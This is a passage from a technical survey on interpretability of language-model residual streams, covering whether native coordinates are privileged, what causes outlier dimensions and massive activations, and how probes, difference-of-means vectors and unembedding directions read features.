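In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a measurement. They assembled images that people had labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with objects, parts, textures, colours and other concepts. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. For each concept, they then divided the area where the marked and labelled regions overlapped by the total area the two covered together. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04.

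They applied the method to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. A random rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80 percent, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. The rotation removed no information from the layer, because the rest of the network could have undone it exactly. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reported a significant drop in both networks it tested.

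The two findings are compatible because the images that rank highest along a random direction can look alike even if the direction doesn't track any concept across a whole dataset. Network Dissection is the stronger test because it uses every image, although it misses neurons that track concepts missing from its labels.

Neither finding carries over directly to the residual stream, because AlexNet applies a ReLU to each neuron, which already privileges those axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) shows how strongly the activation function affects where activations cluster in such layers. In networks given new activation functions with different special directions, the activations clustered only around the new directions.

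### Axes that matter but don't recur

A network may depend on its axes without sharing them with other networks. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested both properties in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They took a small image classifier with 92 percent accuracy and rotated the values in its first layer just before the nonlinearity. They then froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and repeated the procedure one layer at a time.

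Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights. These layers therefore depended on their axes, as expected where a nonlinearity acts on each entry separately.

Brown and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting weights did not learn the same axes. They paired the neurons of two networks one to one to get the best overall match. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match, and at all but the narrowest width, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. The match improved considerably when both networks shared two frozen early blocks. Apparently, many sets of axes work well, and a network's early layers influence which one it learns.

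Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reached a more positive conclusion. Their method lets a neuron divide its match among several partners, so networks of different sizes can be compared. The responses of single neurons recurred across networks more than chance would predict, and rotation weakened the match. Their baseline differed from the untrained networks that Brown and colleagues used. Native axes can recur more than rotated ones and still differ greatly between networks.

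### The rotation control in language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the control to the residual stream in November 2026. They tested 12 language models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers and three are Mamba models, which process text without attention. They took the matching procedure from Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), who had used it to study vision, hearing and the brain in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*.

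To compare two models, de Varda and colleagues ran the same 627 sentences through both and averaged the token vectors in each sentence. Using 60 percent of the sentences, they matched each residual entry in the target model to the source model's entry that correlated with it most strongly, positively or negatively. They measured the correlations of these pairs on a separate 20 percent and averaged them over all the target model's entries to get a score. They repeated the procedure with ten random rotations of the source model's axes.

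They compared Pythia-160M with the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The second Pythia had the highest correlation with native axes, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the others. So the advantage of the native axes doesn't depend on the two models having the same architecture.

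The second kind of target was brain activity, recorded in two experiments while people read the same sentences in an fMRI scanner. Each measured location in their language areas took the place of a target entry. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (17 percent) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (27 percent) in the other. These correlations are low partly because the measurements are noisy. Even at the most reliable locations, responses to the same sentences in two scanning sessions had average correlations of only about 0.09 and 0.13.

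The third kind of target was linguistic. It included yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and people's ratings of words for sensory and emotional qualities. The table gives the average loss in correlation for each target.

| Target | Correlation lost after random rotation | Comparisons with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
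| Brain responses to 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars being insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The average loss was also positive for every target at each of four depths in the models, and statistically significant in 28 of those 32 cases. The result from the brain experiment with 243 sentences is less secure, because the loss became marginal when de Varda and colleagues counted only positive correlations as matches. They attribute this to an artefact in the largest GPT-2 model.

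#### The gap to the best rotation

De Varda and colleagues also used gradient descent to search for the rotation with the highest score. The best rotation beat the native axes on every target in all 12 models. When they used all the language-responsive brain locations, the random, native and best scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other, so the native axes were about a third of the way from random to best in both. The gap between the native axes and the best rotation was larger for the other two kinds of target. In the earlier work on vision networks, the native axes had come much closer to the best rotation.

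A single rotation for all the linguistic targets gave correlations between 0.58 and 0.78, within 0.015 of the scores from rotations fitted separately to each task. A much better set of axes therefore exists for these features. But there are only 23 target labels and ratings, and even the smallest models have 768 residual entries, so each target could easily have its own axis. The result doesn't show that one rotation could do the same for thousands of features.

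#### Sparser readouts

De Varda and colleagues also scaled all the residual entries to the same variance, fitted linear regressions that predicted each linguistic target from all of them together, and computed the kurtosis of the regression weights. A high kurtosis means that the prediction depends mostly on a few entries. In every model, the weights were more concentrated with native axes than with rotated ones. Differences in scale between entries can't explain this, because all entries had the same variance.

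They suggest such a code may help a model keep different kinds of information from interfering with one another, but did not test this. The regressions show what a researcher can read from a few entries, but the model's own layers may read them differently.

#### Growth during training

De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training to find out when the preference appears. The models came in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and the two models in each pair had different random seeds. Before training, the native axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the average was 0.014, and the advantage had grown in all five sizes. Most of the growth came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 training steps.

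In the four larger sizes, the match between native axes peaked early, fell, and then partly recovered. The advantage over rotated axes grew slowly throughout, so it was not simply a result of the models becoming more alike. Training privileges these axes, though only slightly.

### What a difference of 0.02 means for a single entry

Random directions did worse in all 12 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance, but the difference is small. A correlation of 0.27 explains about 7 percent of the variance in the target, and 0.25 explains about 6 percent. Searching the native entries for the best match to a target therefore gives only a slightly better match than searching random directions.

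The score is also an average over hundreds or thousands of matches, so a difference of 0.02 could come from a slight preference across all the axes or a strong preference in a few. The average doesn't show that any particular axis is worth naming.

Even a good match doesn't rule out other meanings. If an entry has a correlation of 0.27 with words' emotional ratings, something else accounts for 93 percent of the variation in its value.

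The results of de Varda and colleagues rule out the view that native residual entries are exactly as good as random directions, so an entry that seems to track grammatical number may be worth following up. But the finding needs its own evidence, including a comparison with the best match among random axes.

### Reading features from signs

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for the native axes. It argues that the sign of each entry in the residual stream carries content, that its size carries confidence, and that the signs alone are enough to read features without learning new directions.

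Nalagatla ran each token in a model's vocabulary through the model separately and recorded the sign of each entry in a late residual vector. For a category such as animals, the method starts with 50 example tokens and keeps the entries whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. It then scores any token by the share of these entries that have the expected sign. Nalagatla measured AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. In the four language models tested, the average AUC across 175 categories ranged from 0.975 to 0.993, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for the best single entry.

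When Nalagatla kept only the sign of each entry in the final vector, replacing the entry with 1 or −1, the expected next token stayed among the models' top five predictions for 60 to 93 percent of 200 prompts.

#### The missing control

Nalagatla's controls rule out several alternative explanations. In untrained models, the best single entries had an average AUC of only 0.60 to 0.68, so training matters. All 175 categories scored above the 95th percentile of results from random sets of 50 tokens. Randomly rearranging the signs before predicting the next token reduced accuracy to zero. But none of the controls rotates the trained activations, so they don't show that signs work better on the native axes than on random ones.

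Mathematically, signs should work well on random axes too. If the angle between two vectors is θ degrees, then after a random rotation their signs match in a fraction 1 − θ/180 of entries, on average. Suppose a residual vector has 2,560 entries, an animal token lies 80 degrees from the average animal direction, and an unrelated token lies at 90 degrees. After the rotation, the animal token should match the signs of the average direction in about 1,422 entries and the unrelated token in about 1,280. These counts typically vary by only about 25, so counting matching signs easily separates the two tokens.

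Replacing entries with their signs may even distort a vector less after a random rotation. On random axes, the vector of signs has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the original vector. On the native axes, the similarity is about 0.59 for the earlier vector with half its squared length in one entry.

The missing experiment only requires rotating the stored vectors and repeating the analysis. Subtracting the average vector first would be important. If a few native entries have large averages, a rotation without this step would spread those averages over all the entries and push many signs the same way for every token.

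Nalagatla also compared the method with a trained linear classifier, which raised the average AUC by only 0.018. The signs of the classifier's weights agreed with the single-entry results in 99.9 percent of cases, which Nalagatla took as evidence that it had learned to read native axes. But a weighted sum of many entries measures a direction, and an ordinary linear classifier can make the same predictions after any rotation. The comparison shows that counting signs approximates that direction well.

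#### Changing the signs

Nalagatla also flipped the signs of a category's entries near the models' output. In 18 of 20 tests, this lowered the average pre-softmax score of the category's tokens by 5 to 24 points. Flipping the same number of random entries lowered it by at most 4.3 points. The pattern as a whole therefore affects what the model produces.

Another control set the same entries to their expected signs and had little effect. Nalagatla took this as evidence that signs matter rather than sizes, but acknowledged that most of the important entries already had the expected sign. The control barely changed the vector, so its small effect is weak evidence for that conclusion.

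The flips worked only when they included more than roughly 200 to 500 entries, and flipping a single entry did nothing. The entries associated with a category also changed from layer to layer, overlapping no more than expected by chance. Both findings are evidence against giving a single residual entry a fixed meaning.

#### Whether the two results conflict

The measurements are compatible because they test different things. De Varda and colleagues matched one axis to each target and found that native axes did slightly better than random ones. Nalagatla found that many entries combined were enough to recognise a category. In one of the models, features found without labels used an average of about 900 of the 2,560 entries. Both results are consistent with each entry carrying a little information about many features.

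The two papers disagree about how much a better basis would help. Nalagatla writes that learned rotations bring almost no benefit, which may be true for someone who combines hundreds of entries to detect a category. De Varda and colleagues found a large benefit for someone who wants each axis to stand for one thing. Nalagatla does not claim that the native axes are unique or optimal, and without a rotation control, the paper's results don't show that they are better than random axes.

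### Mistakes that can change the result

The easiest mistake is to choose the best axis using the same data used to score it. De Varda and colleagues tested the matches between models on about 125 sentences. With that many sentences, the best of 768 pure-noise entries would have a correlation of about 0.3 with any given target, which is higher than the real average of 0.27. Choosing the match on one set of sentences and scoring it on another removes this inflation.

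The held-out data also have to be independent of the data used for matching. In the brain experiments, people read several sentences in a row from the same passage, so neighbouring sentences shared a topic and some of the slow fMRI signal. De Varda and colleagues therefore held out whole passages.

First tokens cause a less obvious problem. De Varda and colleagues found that in most of their models, the first token's vector was orders of magnitude longer than the others, and sometimes a final punctuation mark's vector was too. They excluded these vectors because including them inflated their results.

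For example, suppose one entry is 1,000 at the first token of every sentence and about 1 elsewhere. Its average is about 100 in a ten-token sentence and 50 in a twenty-token sentence, so it tracks sentence length. If another model has a similar entry, the two will match almost perfectly. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the axes, where it outweighs the ordinary values and weakens the remaining matches. The native axes then seem to have a large advantage that comes only from sentence length.

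The same tokens can distort an average kurtosis. If one token in 100 has a kurtosis of 900 and the rest have 3, the average is about 12, even though the axes look arbitrary for 99 percent of the tokens. Reporting the median as well, or leaving out the first token, would reveal this.

Similarity scores also depend on how neurons are matched. Khosla and Williams warn that matching each neuron in one network to its best partner in another makes a wide network look similar to almost anything. They describe two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common but both match a six-neuron network perfectly. De Varda and colleagues used this kind of matching, so their raw scores don't reliably show which models are most alike. The drops in score after rotation are safer to interpret, because rotation doesn't change a model's number of axes.

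## Finding what makes some residual-stream coordinates unusually large

Most residual-stream coordinates differ only slightly from random directions, but a few have far larger values than the others across many tokens. Researchers call these outlier dimensions. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reached values up to 20 times larger than those of other coordinates.

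If the coordinate axes were arbitrary, a feature of length 100 should add only about 3 to a typical entry of a residual stream with 1,280 entries. Theory therefore did not predict the unusually large coordinates, and something in the model or its training must have made the axes unequal.

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues separated the question of what these coordinates represent from the question of why they lie along native axes. A large vector may be useful to a model without needing to be concentrated in one entry. They studied the second question by removing possible causes one at a time.

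### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

A 200-million-parameter model, run on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions in a typical layer, with more in later layers. Any value above 6 or below −6 counted as an outlier.

Some coordinates become unusually large even when LayerNorm doesn't depend on the axes. LayerNorm had seemed the likely cause because it was the only operation on the residual stream that did. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a substitute that doesn't subtract the average and multiplies every entry by the same learned gain, so it works identically in any rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

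Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues took the trained model with the substitute normalisation and rotated all its weights, which would not change its output if there were no rounding. The loss rose very slightly on average, by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds, so the trained model did not need its original coordinates for precision.

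Rounding could still have affected the gradients during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. One model used the same rotation whenever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream, so all its layers worked in one set of axes and the stream between them used another. The other model used a separate rotation for every read and write, so its layers had no axes in common.

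Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, Elhage and colleagues found that the activations just before the MLPs, once rotated back into the layers' own axes, had tails about as heavy as those in the original model. In the model with separate rotations, the tails were slight even in the layers' own axes.

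The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the layers' weights are stored, and become large only when many layers share those axes. Since both models trained normally, Elhage and colleagues regarded the alignment as a side effect of training that the model doesn't need. They considered the result strong but not conclusive evidence against rounding as the cause.

"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" tentatively attributes the unusually large coordinates to Adam, the training algorithm, because Adam was the strongest remaining known influence that treats weight coordinates separately. The paper does not test this by training a model without Adam, and it acknowledges that an unidentified mechanism could still be responsible.

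### Why Adam depends on the axes

At each training step, the gradient gives the direction in weight space in which the model's error rises fastest. Plain gradient descent moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and changes the weight by

−η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam corrects both averages for having started at zero, so on the first step m is the gradient itself and √v is its absolute value. The division leaves only the sign, and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about η.

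Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient is (3, 1). Ignoring the minus sign, Adam's first step points along (1, 1), which is 27 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient's coordinates become (3.16, 0), and Adam steps along (1, 0), which is the gradient's direction. The error and the starting point are the same in both cases, but Adam takes a different step because the axes have changed.

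Plain gradient descent takes the same step with either set of axes, written as (3, 1) in the old axes and (3.16, 0) in the new ones. Momentum, which averages past gradients, doesn't change this, because averaging vectors and then rotating the result is the same as rotating them first.

Adam can therefore privilege axes that the architecture leaves arbitrary. The example doesn't explain why a few coordinates grow so much larger than the others, so it shows only that Adam is a plausible cause.

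### Replacing Adam

In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD.

In this small model, whether outliers appeared depended on the optimizer. But SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, and it differs from Adam in other ways besides how it treats the axes. A cleaner test would keep Adam and change only the axes it works in.

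Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, built such an optimizer, called OrthoAdam. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back before changing the weights. In GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, the kurtosis was 140 with ordinary Adam, 5.0 with SGD and momentum, 3.2 with SGD alone and 3.0 with OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam performed nearly as well as Adam, with a perplexity of 26.8 against 26.6.

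These models also used a normalisation with a single gain and an altered softmax in attention. When Kaul and colleagues undid either change, the outliers came back even with the rotated optimizer. The kurtosis was 188 with LayerNorm, 381 with an RMSNorm that had a separate gain for each coordinate, and 323 with the ordinary softmax.

Adam's dependence on the axes is therefore not the only source of outliers. Elhage and colleagues still found outliers after removing the separate gains, so the gains aren't necessary for outliers, but they could still cause them. If two causes can each produce an effect, removing only one leaves the effect in place, so testing them one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

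During training, each gain is a separate parameter that scales one native coordinate. The gains can be folded into the next weight matrix after training, but a model trained with them can learn differently from one trained without them, even when the two compute the same function.

#### The part played by normalisation

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) also points to a combination of causes. The researchers compared AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, to SOAP, which runs the same algorithm in rotated axes estimated from the gradients. They also designed a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers. Their kurtosis measure equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large on average, so their numbers aren't comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.

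| 125-million-parameter model | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Usual normalisation, AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 |
| Usual normalisation, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 |
| No usual normalisation, AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 |
| No usual normalisation, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 |

Either change alone removed most of the outliers, and the model with both had the lowest perplexity. At the larger scale of 7 billion parameters, a standard model trained with AdamW reached a kurtosis above 600, while one with the new block stayed below 10 and had about the same loss. Lowering the learning rate or increasing Adam's ε also reduced outliers. A larger ε makes Adam's steps depend less on each weight's own gradient history.

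Separate gains can't be the only part of normalisation that matters, because He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis with a version that had no gains. They link outliers to how similar the vectors of different tokens are. Squaring the dot products between all pairs of token vectors and adding them up gives the same total as doing this for all pairs of coordinates, with each coordinate treated as a vector of its values across tokens. This total is large when tokens are very similar. Their kurtosis measures the part of it that comes from pairing each coordinate with itself. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8.

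Similarity between tokens explains a large shared vector better than it explains a large coordinate. Suppose every token in a two-coordinate model has the vector (10, 0). The kurtosis is 2, the maximum. If every token instead has (7.07, 7.07), the tokens are just as similar and their vectors just as long, but the kurtosis is 1, the minimum. He and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't rigorous, because the similarity can appear as correlations between coordinates instead of high kurtosis. Something that depends on the axes, such as Adam, must still align the shared vector with one of them.

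### Large values on a few tokens

Some large values, which researchers call massive activations, occur on only a few tokens, most often the first token of a text. They can be much larger than the values in ordinary outlier dimensions, and they relate to attention differently.

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads then put most of their weight on a token that contributes little, called an attention sink. The first token is a natural choice because every later token can attend to it. Kaul and colleagues trained a model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to one another, and the fifth token became the sink instead.

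Massive activations can help create an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how normalisation turns a token vector with a few huge entries into a sparse vector that is nearly the same in every text. The token's key is then nearly constant too, so heads can easily learn to attend to it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), one MLP writes the huge values into the residual stream once a single coordinate of its input passes a threshold. That native coordinate therefore has a causal role, although the role has little to do with the meaning of the text.

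Kaul and colleagues used an altered softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, so a head's weights can add up to less than 1 and the head can attend to almost nothing. They measured kurtosis separately for the first token and the other tokens in two kinds of 130-million-parameter model, all with a single normalisation gain.

| Model | Softmax | Optimizer | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
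|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style | Ordinary | Adam | 515 | 142 |
| GPT-2 style | Altered | Adam | 175 | 144 |
| GPT-2 style | Ordinary | Rotated Adam | 446 | 20 |
| GPT-2 style | Altered | Rotated Adam | 10 | 7 |
| Llama 2 style | Ordinary | Adam | 435 | 170 |
| Llama 2 style | Altered | Adam | 208 | 181 |
| Llama 2 style | Ordinary | Rotated Adam | 436 | 170 |
| Llama 2 style | Altered | Rotated Adam | 4 | 7 |

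In the GPT-2-style models, the softmax mainly affected the first token and the optimizer mainly affected the others. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are unrelated. The Llama-style models fit that conclusion less well, because rotating Adam had no effect until they also changed the softmax.

Current large models give clearer evidence that outlier dimensions can exist without massive activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined four open models in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. In Qwen3-235B, coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 on the first token, and coordinate 1423 is also unusually large on most other tokens. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS uses learned parameters as a built-in sink. It has no massive activations and no attention sinks on real tokens, but it still has outlier dimensions.

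A researcher who finds a huge coordinate should therefore first check which tokens it is huge on, though the same coordinate can be involved in both phenomena.

### Models trained with Muon

Until recently, nearly all large language models were trained with Adam or a close relative, so it was hard to find large models trained any other way. Models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, now offer a comparison. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with a variant of Muon.

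Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the matrix's strength along each. Muon averages recent gradients, then replaces the average's Σ with equal strengths, so its step is approximately UVᵀ. Rotating the axes of the weight matrix's inputs or outputs rotates V or U respectively, and the step rotates in the same way. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, contrast this with Adam, which updates each coordinate independently.

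If Adam alone caused the outliers, switching to Muon should remove them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They tried Muon both with and without Adam for the embeddings, because Muon users commonly keep Adam there. They also tried a normalisation with a single gain shared by all coordinates, and extra learned matrices next to the embedding and unembedding that can spread large values over many coordinates.

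| Training set-up | Excess kurtosis | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Adam throughout | 1,818.56 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 | 41.0 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, extra matrices | 703.23 | 40.0 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, single gain | 66.69 | 41.8 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, single gain, extra matrices | 0.04 | 41.4 |

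Switching to Muon made little difference when Adam still trained the embeddings. Even with Muon for all parameters, excess kurtosis was above 300. It fell to zero only when Park and colleagues also modified the gains and the embeddings, which is consistent with what Kaul and colleagues found in much smaller models. A model trained with this final set-up on a trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers.

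The model's heads still concentrated their attention on particular tokens, even though it had no massive activations. Evidently, a huge residual value can produce an attention sink but isn't required for one.

#### Where the evidence conflicts

*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimizers on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It divided the largest entry of each vector by the median entry. Muon gave the lowest ratios, as expected, but Shampoo gave the highest. Shampoo's result is surprising because it also works in rotated axes, and He and colleagues had found few outliers with a closely related optimizer.

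Some of the disagreement may come from where the ratio was measured. Vlassis and colleagues report it just before the output layer, where He and colleagues found similar kurtosis with and without the usual normalisation. The architecture may also matter, because Vlassis and colleagues used a version of OLMo 2, an open language model that normalises what each step writes to the residual stream, and the gains in that kind of normalisation can privilege the native axes whatever the optimizer. They also found that higher learning rates raised the ratio for every optimizer, including Muon.

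The choice of optimizer seems to matter less in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon on eight tasks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on two. These differences are weak evidence of how outliers arise, since fine-tuning starts from a model that may already have them.

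### Whether the large coordinates have a function

An outlier dimension that is large on nearly every token reveals little about any particular token. Kaul and colleagues suspect that these coordinates are artefacts of the optimizer and represent nothing meaningful in the text. *TWEO* (2026) similarly describes extreme outliers as artefacts that training produces mechanically, regardless of the data.

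Qiu and colleagues argue that the large coordinates control the size of the others through normalisation. For example, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, −1, 1, 1) unchanged because its root mean square is 1. If the last entry is 7 instead, the root mean square is 3.61, and the first three entries shrink to 0.28, −0.28 and 0.28. The last entry becomes 1.94, but multiplying it by a small gain can almost remove it before the next layer reads the vector. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 304 was large on nearly all tokens and that its gain was as low as 0.004, while most gains were near 1.

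Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by capping activations during training. Their standard model had 2 billion parameters, and its largest activations reached about 6,000. Training failed with a cap of 100. It finished with a cap of 1,000, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 1.970. These caps also affect massive activations, so they repeated the test on a model with gated attention, which can scale down a head's output directly and has little need for attention sinks. This model trained successfully even with a cap of 10, and its loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. Most of the damage from capping the standard model therefore came from disrupting attention, and much less came from limiting the outlier dimensions.

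Qiu and colleagues then added a small learned gate after each normalisation in the model with gated attention, giving it another way to rescale its activations. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved to 1.951. The model was still trained with Adam, so Adam doesn't inevitably produce outliers of the usual size. The result also supports the idea that large values serve to rescale activations, since they shrank once the model could do this directly. Qiu and colleagues don't explain why this rescaling helps training.

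The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a coordinate can be nearly independent of the text and still affect the computation by shrinking the other coordinates during normalization. This doesn't require a native axis. RMSNorm's scaling factor depends only on the vector's total length, so a large component spread over a thousand coordinates would shrink the rest just as much. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that models with rotated residual streams trained normally. A native axis may still be convenient because RMSNorm has a separate gain for each coordinate, and a single small gain can suppress a component that lies along one axis but not one spread over many.

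The raw size of an outlier dimension doesn't reliably show how important it is for interpretation. Suppose two unrelated tokens both have 50 in coordinate 304, and their remaining entries form perpendicular vectors of length 10. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, almost entirely because of that one coordinate. If its gain is 0.004 and the other gains are 1, the vectors that reach the next layer have a cosine similarity below 0.001. This is another reason to apply the gains before comparing residual vectors.

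### Outliers and the alignment of features

Whatever makes a coordinate large does not necessarily make it meaningful. In 2026, de Varda and colleagues measured a slight advantage for native axes. A handful of outlier dimensions would not easily explain this advantage, because the native axes still gave sparser readouts when every coordinate had the same variance.

Adam could cause both the unusually large coordinates and the slight alignment of features with coordinates, since it treats every coordinate separately and not just the few that become large. But Caples and Neuhaus, Kaul and colleagues, and Park and colleagues all used kurtosis to judge whether their changes had worked, and a slight alignment could have survived those changes without showing up in the kurtosis. Conversely, a model could have one enormous coordinate while its features point in random directions in all the others.

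To test whether the optimizer also affects alignment, one could train matched models with Adam and with rotated Adam, then apply the rotation control of de Varda and colleagues to both. If the advantage of the native axes disappeared along with the outliers, Adam's coordinates would be a likely common cause; otherwise, the weaker alignment would need another explanation.

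## Choosing directions to read in the residual stream

De Varda and colleagues could always find a rotation that beat the native axes, so better directions for reading the residual stream do exist. To find them, a researcher needs something to search with, such as a set of texts with a known property, the words the model can output, or a large collection of activations on which to train a sparse autoencoder. Directions from any of these sources rotate with the stream, so they don't depend on the native axes.

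### Labelled examples

The simplest method is a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on texts that have some property and texts that lack it, averages the residual vectors of each group at one layer, and subtracts:

v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it).

Projecting a new activation onto v gives a reading of the property. Anything common to both groups cancels out, including an outlier dimension that is equally large on every token.

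The difference of means also includes any other average difference between the groups. Suppose French points along (1, 0) and legal prose along (0, 1), and 80 percent of the French texts are legal prose but only 20 percent of the non-French texts are. The difference of means is then (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees away from the French direction. Using pairs of texts that differ only in language would avoid this.

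A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the property from the activation:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities p match the labels. The probe can ignore legal prose if French is easy to read directly, but it will use any correlated property that improves its predictions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that if the French texts are disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also learn to read gender.

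The two methods also find different directions. Suppose French adds (1, 0) to the stream and legal prose adds (1, 1). A difference of means over balanced texts gives (1, 0) for French, but projecting onto (1, 0) also picks up legal prose. A good probe uses (1, −1), which gives 1 for French and 0 for legal prose. So the direction to add to make an activation more French is 45 degrees from the direction that reads French without picking up legal prose. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the same point with overlapping features for "cat" and "happy" that two probes can still separate perfectly.

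In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), Yao, Li and Liu warn against treating a probe's weights w and a difference of means v as the same kind of object just because both are lists of d numbers. If an invertible matrix A changes the activations h to Ah, v becomes Av, but w becomes the inverse transpose of A times w. If A is a rotation, its inverse transpose is A itself, so both vectors rotate the same way. The cosine similarity between them is therefore well defined in a residual stream with RMSNorm, but not inside an attention head.

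The penalty used in training a probe also affects which direction it finds. Researchers often penalise the sum of the squared weights, which treats all directions alike. Penalising the sum of their absolute values would favour weights concentrated on a few native axes.

Both methods find only what the researcher thought to label, and both assume one direction is enough. Yao and colleagues mention the days of the week and the months, which some models arrange in a circle, so reading them takes two dimensions.

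High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. A probe can also score poorly only because the fitting went wrong. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, trained probes for 27 concepts and got an average accuracy above 99 percent in two models, but in Gemma-2-9B the probes scored 50 percent on 25 of the concepts. They had not subtracted the average activation first, and they suspect that this interacted badly with Gemma's normalisation.

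Changing the activations is a better test of whether the model uses a direction. Arditi and colleagues, whose work Yao and colleagues discuss, computed a difference-of-means vector for refusing a request. Adding it to the activations affected refusals, and so did removing the component along it in a separate experiment. The vector's length matters for addition but not for removal, so the two results support slightly different claims.

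### The model's output

The unembedding matrix has one vector u for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is u·h, where h is the residual vector after the final normalisation. The difference between the scores of "queen" and "king" is therefore (u_queen − u_king)·h. Because of the softmax, this difference is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At the last layer, a researcher can therefore read the direction u_queen − u_king without training a probe and know what it means. If the stream's coordinates are rotated, the unembedding vectors rotate with them, so the reading doesn't depend on the choice of basis.

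Only differences between unembedding vectors are fixed in this way. Adding the same vector to all of them shifts every token's score by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. For example, adding (1, 1) to the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (2, 1) and (1, 2). The angle between them falls from 90 degrees to about 37, but their difference is still (1, −1). The direction of a single token's unembedding vector is therefore arbitrary unless the researcher first subtracts the average unembedding.

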